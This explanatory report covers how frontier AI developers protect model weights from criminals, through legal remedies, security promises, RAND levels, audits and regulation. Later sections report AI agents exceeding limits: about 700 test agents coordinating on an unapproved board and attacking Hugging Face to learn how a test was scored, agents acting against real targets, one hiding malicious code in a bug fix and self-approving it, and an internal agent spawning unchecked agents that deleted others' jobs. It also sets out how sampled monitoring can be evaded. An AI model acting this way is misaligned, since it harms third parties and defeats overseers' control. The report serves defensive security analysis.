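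Finding a mark that survives distillation doesn't prove that anyone took the weights. In Sun and colleagues' test, 50 mathematics answers among 1,000 training examples were enough to pass on the mark, so the suspect may have trained on answers it bought from the public service, or even on ones that other customers had posted online. Secret questions that stop working after distillation are better evidence of a stolen file, so a developer has reason to plant both kinds of mark.

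### Trade secrets, break-ins and copyright

In the United States and the EU, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Unpublished model weights fit this definition well. To win a lawsuit, the developer must also show that somebody acquired or used them improperly. After a break-in, the weights' value and the theft are usually obvious, so the defendant's best argument is often that the developer didn't take reasonable measures. A company that let every employee download the weights, or shared copies without a confidentiality agreement, could lose even if nobody disputes the theft. Courts don't require perfect security, but they expect stronger protection for a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars than for a customer list.

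Stolen weights stop being a trade secret once they are published. The developer can still sue the thief and anyone who used the weights knowing they were stolen, but it has little legal recourse against people who later find them in good faith. Distillation is even harder to challenge in court, because American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering.

Laws against computer misuse, such as the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, punish unauthorised access. Prosecutors don't have to show that the weights were secret or who owned them, so these laws work well against a gang that hacked its way in. They are less useful against insiders. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren* that someone entitled to open a file doesn't break the American act by opening it for a bad purpose.

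Copyright is the least certain legal claim. A developer can argue that weights are like a compiled computer program, which copyright protects, and that people chose the data, design and training settings that produced them. The opposing argument is that no person chose any of the numbers. American copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone isn't enough for protection. No leading judgment has settled the question. The code that runs the model is clearly protected, so a developer has a stronger case if the thieves published that too.

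The dispute over copyright in model weights matters because copyright offers the quickest remedy. American websites that receive a proper copyright notice normally remove the material without waiting for a court, to protect themselves from liability. Meta used such notices against copies of LLaMA, and no court ruled on whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

### Remedies against an anonymous gang abroad

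| Remedy | Effect on the gang | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the police | Possible arrests or seized servers, usually months later | May deter buyers |
| Lawsuit over trade secrets | Little, unless it has a name and assets within reach | Can stop a company from using the model and win damages |
| Lawsuit against unnamed defendants | Can expose members and take down their websites | Hosts and payment companies must hand over records |
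| Copyright notice | None | Removes copies from cooperative websites, but not from file-sharing networks |
| Closing accounts | Interrupts its use of rented computers | Affects only providers that cooperate |

Police catch some of these criminals, as the two arrests in the TeamPCP case suggest, but an arrest doesn't retrieve a file that others have already copied. A civil court can act before anyone knows the thieves' names. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people who had used stolen keys to its AI service to produce harmful images, and the court let the company seize a website they depended on. Two months later Microsoft named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure hurt the group because it needed a working website and a steady supply of keys, but a gang with its own copy of the weights needs only computers and can move to another provider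 when one closes its account.

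## Judging whether a developer's protection is good enough

A developer can do little once its weights are stolen, so customers, investors and regulators need to judge its security beforehand. They can't test the defences and mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes. They should first check which attackers the developer does not promise to stop.

### Which attackers the promises leave out

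Anthropic writes down the exceptions to its security promise, which makes the promise easy to check. The version history of its safety policy shows that it widened the exception for insiders on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it activated ASL-3 eight days later, which suggests that it could not have met the older standard in time.

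The exception still stands. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic placed three kinds of attacker outside ASL-3:

- state programmes that target the company specifically
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from flaws no vendor knows about
- sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to the systems that process weights

States and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page successor report.

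ASL-3's exception for about ten groups matters most for judging protection against criminals, because some of those groups, which Anthropic doesn't name, may be criminal gangs. RAND's experts rated crime syndicates in general 4 out of 5 for attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop syndicates that attack this way, while ASL-3 makes an exception for the groups that are best at it.

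The exception for insiders may also cover people who have never worked for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, and some of their staff presumably have access to machines that process the weights. If the exception is read broadly, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop any of them from stealing the weights.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It includes protection on the level of RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite that separated the company's commitments from these recommendations, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it "cannot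 assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but calls such targets public goals, not hard commitments.

The other large American developers promise different things, and their documents are harder to compare because each company uses its own terms.

| Developer and document | Promise about weights | Exception or gap |
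|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Keep or improve ASL-3, which is aimed at most non-state attackers | States, about ten non-state groups, sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Security that meets the company's own "High" standard for models with High capability | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
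| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 | Roughly SL2 for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | The levels are recommendations, and Google's adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 | Protection against hacking and exfiltration for models it considers high or critical risk | For critical risk, only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
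| xAI, Risk Management Framework of August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | No stated exceptions, but too little detail to check the claim |

xAI makes the broadest claim about criminals and gives the least support for it. Google's document has a different weakness. A model that is good at hacking is probably the kind criminals want most, yet Google recommends SL2 for it, one level below the one meant for crime syndicates. It may guard such models better than its framework asks, but the framework doesn't oblige it to.

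OpenAI's written framework may soon be out of date, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite it after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Section 4.4 is worth keeping. According to attacksurfaceai's newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI accepts there that models used only inside the company may need more security than public ones, which is unusual among such policies. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a promise that covers only released models leaves out the ones most worth stealing. The newsletter argues that these models need enough protection to stop RAND's OC4 attackers, the class above crime syndicates.

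### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three (SL-3) on RAND's scale. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

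Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In Protothema's account, neither company disputed the rating. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

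Most of the coverage was about China. SL3 is two levels below the protection RAND thinks necessary against the best state operations, and in August Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer met that standard. The rating is much more reassuring about criminals, since SL3 is the level meant to stop them. Free Press Journal concludes that the existing safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals.

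But a company "slightly below" level three could still have a serious gap. RAND's levels are lists of measures, so a company that lacks only a few of them is below the level. If it lacks measures against insiders, a gang that bribes an engineer could succeed even if ten hackers would fail. Anthropic's own exceptions suggest this gap, since SL3 covers insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. An assessor could put Anthropic below level three for that reason alone, even if every control they checked worked.

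The public reports don't explain who carried out the assessments, when, or what they inspected. The assessors may have toured data centres and read logs, or they may have only compared the companies' written answers with RAND's list. The reports also don't make clear whether the assessments covered the cloud companies that host the models, or whether they covered every model or only the newest. RAND (2024) meant its benchmarks as guidelines, not as part of a compliance regime, so there is no official examiner or agreed pass mark, and two careful assessors could reach different results. The rating estimates how well the companies could resist a theft, as Newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report points out, and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model.

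Still, the rating matches what Anthropic has published about itself, and neither company is known to have rejected it. When RAND published its scale in May 2024, it listed seven urgent measures, such as keeping weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access, and thought developers could adopt them all within a year. Two and a half years later, the two companies with perhaps the most to protect had apparently not quite reached the level of security meant to stop criminals.

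### Audits, simulated break-ins and incident reports

Certificates are the most common outside evidence of a developer's security. A SOC 2 Type 2 report means that an accountant has checked that a company's security controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has a proper system for managing security. Both help prevent careless mistakes, such as leaving an account open after somebody leaves the company. But the company has a large say in which systems and controls the auditor examines, and neither standard was written with model weights in mind. Anthropic says that it has tried to align its programme broadly with these standards and to extend them to weights. A customer should ask whether the auditor examined those extensions.

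Auditors can also confirm that a control exists without learning whether it works. Anthropic found an example in its own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, which usually asks a person before it runs an unfamiliar command. An auditor would have found many approvals, but the company judged this review weak even against harmful commands with simple disguises, because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop paying attention.

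Anthropic's risk reports list ten security controls for its weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and approval by a second person. The August version has caveats on six of the controls, but Anthropic redacted them, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six controls are affected. Redaction is a reasonable way to keep weaknesses from attackers, but it means that only somebody with the full text can judge the controls. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, may ask for an outside review of such reports, but had not done so for the August one, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

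A simulated break-in, in which a company hires experts to attack it, is better evidence than a certificate because the attackers look for whatever works instead of following a list. An employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise tested monitoring, not the protection of weights, but it shows how much a single outsider can find.

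Failed simulations are much less informative than successful ones. Suppose five independent teams try to steal a developer's weights and all fail. If each had really had a 45 per cent chance, all five would still have failed about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

If testers try to steal a model five times and fail every time, their true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 10 per cent would take 29 failures in a row, and no developer is likely to pay for 29 realistic attempts. Testers also work under limits that criminals don't face. They rarely bribe or threaten real employees, they normally have to leave the developer's suppliers alone, and they have weeks instead of months. A developer should therefore publish what the testers were allowed to do and how long its security team took to notice them.

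Incident reports describe real failures, so outsiders can learn more from them than from promises. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from Anthropic's August report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or customer data. But the company learned of it from an outside tip, so its quick response is little evidence that it can detect such access itself.

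According to the same report, a setting had switched off the biological-misuse filters for these vendors' staff for eleven months. It had also switched off the log of what the filters would have caught, so the usual records contained no sign of the problem. The main limit of this kind of evidence is that companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models, during tests of their hacking skills, got into real organisations' computers because a supplier had left a test environment connected to the internet. A letter published by the office of the American congressman Greg Casar notes that the earliest case happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing suggests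 Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these cases.

A developer that publishes reports of its security failures shouldn't be judged worse than one that publishes none. Customers can reasonably treat a lack of reports as a bad sign, at least from a developer large enough to be a regular target. The details to compare between reports are how the developer discovered the failure, how long that took, and whether the same kind of failure happens again.

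### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. The state's attorney general can therefore enforce what a developer has promised, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

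For this reason, an outsider should read the document a company has published to comply with the law as well as its safety policy. Anthropic, for instance, addresses legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate compliance documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

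The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring protection, not just a description of it. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

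The law does not define "adequate", but the EU's voluntary code of practice gives some guidance. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outside non-state groups and insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. A promise that excludes sophisticated insiders seems hard to reconcile with the code's wording, although a company could argue that covering ordinary insiders is enough to comply.

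Only the EU's penalties are large enough to change a leading developer's security budget. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, more than the hypothetical $250 million loss from a stolen model. California's $1 million penalty is less than such a company would pay a handful of engineers. California's law is useful mainly because it makes companies publish something others can check.

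### What AI agents do to RAND's scale

RAND's scale sorts attackers by people, time, money and starting access. When RAND published it in 2024, attackers usually had to hire more people to get more work done.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents in environments that it believed were isolated. METR investigated afterwards and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the agents reportedly did in hours what would take a skilled human weeks.

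No class on the scale fits this attack. Seven hundred agents are closer to OC5's 1,000 people than to OC3's ten, but the attack lasted one weekend, about as long as RAND allows an amateur. The cost of the agents isn't public, but at about $85 per run, the cost of an Opus run in UK AISI's tests, 700 runs would cost about $60,000, a small part of a syndicate's budget.

The comparison has limits. An agent isn't equivalent to a professional, and many of the 700 probably repeated each other's work. Nobody has timed a human team on the same break-in, so "weeks" is a guess. Hugging Face also exists to share files with the public, while a developer that follows SL3 keeps its weights on machines used for nothing else. Criminals would have to bypass a strong commercial model's safeguards or use a weaker open-weight model.

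Some evidence suggests that criminals already work this way. The ransomware group Aurora has reportedly used a coding agent, as JadePuffer did to deliver ENCFORGE. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that in one case it describes, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took 2,100 cloud login tokens from 40 companies in 34 hours. In another, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for making software attacks. Anthropic (2026) concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals.

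Anthropic describes only the misuse it caught, and as a company that sells AI, it has some interest in showing how powerful AI is. But its earlier work supports the point that an attack can be dangerous without using many different techniques. In an analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to a 2025 espionage campaign that used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out because an AI agent ran its stages.

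AI agents make mistakes that a professional would avoid. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with internet access, and in ten runs the models took unauthorised action against real targets, according to rud.is. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack by hiding malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, but it submitted the fix to the wrong free software project, where it used a second account to approve it.

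An attacker's mistakes matter less when attempts are cheap. Suppose each attack on a developer has a 1 per cent chance of success and criminals can afford ten a year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 10 per cent. If AI agents made attempts ten times cheaper and the criminals made 100 a year, that chance would rise to 63 per cent, even though each attempt would still have only a 1 per cent chance. RAND's ratings would not show this change because they cover single operations.

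Anthropic's exception for about ten non-state groups is probably the first part of its promise to go out of date. The company set that number in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 could build attacks on software from start to finish. If a group with modest skills can now find unknown flaws with a downloaded model, well over ten groups can likely carry out the attacks Anthropic excluded, and some of the new ones will be criminals. Anthropic gave another reason in August to expect more attempts, which is that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close easier routes such as distillation and anonymous accounts.

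AI agents working inside a developer are also a new kind of insider. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of very sensitive computers. Old instructions made the agent start others with their permission checks switched off, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Anthropic found out only when one deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. An attacker who took control of such an agent through hidden instructions would have had an insider's access without bribing anyone. The company says it has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this.

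### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, and they have advantages that intruders lack. They can give a model all their logs and source code, and a frontier developer can use its best model with the safeguards off. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

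Anthropic uses Claude to review changes to its code and to search records of its agents' work for suspicious behaviour. In February 2026 it reported that the monitoring model had caught 91 per cent of 187 invented attacks and 98 per cent of 46 others written by outside researchers. The model also raised about 10,000 alarms a week, which other models filtered and summarised, leaving about 20 records for a person to read. By August, the number read had risen to about 50. The tests covered misbehaving AI rather than human thieves, though a monitor of this kind could look for both. A determined attacker would also be harder to spot than an invented one.

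A monitoring system can detect problems only in the activity it checks. In August Anthropic's system checked 25 per cent of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. If it chooses at random which requests to check in that other traffic, an intruder who makes 100 requests there has an 82 per cent chance of having none of them checked. With 1,000 requests, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in the traffic checked at 0.2 per cent. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all critical development work and to have AI search them.

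It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Anthropic found that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, which favours attackers wherever a developer depends on quick software updates. But some defences depend very little on how skilled or numerous the attackers are. A limit on outgoing traffic delays an AI agent as much as a person. A security key won't work on a fake login page, however well an AI has written the phishing email, and a second person still has to approve access to the weights. Measures that relied on attacks being slow or tedious, such as keeping a system's design obscure or leaving weekend alerts until Monday, have lost much of their value.

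An outsider who wants to know whether a developer can withstand criminals in 2027 should therefore ask about the controls that still work against a thousand cheap attempts. The developer should be able to state the limit on traffic from the servers that hold its model weights, how many people can read the weights, and what share of internal activity is checked by people or software. It should also be able to say how long its security team took to notice the last simulated break-in, and whether that exercise was on a weekend.
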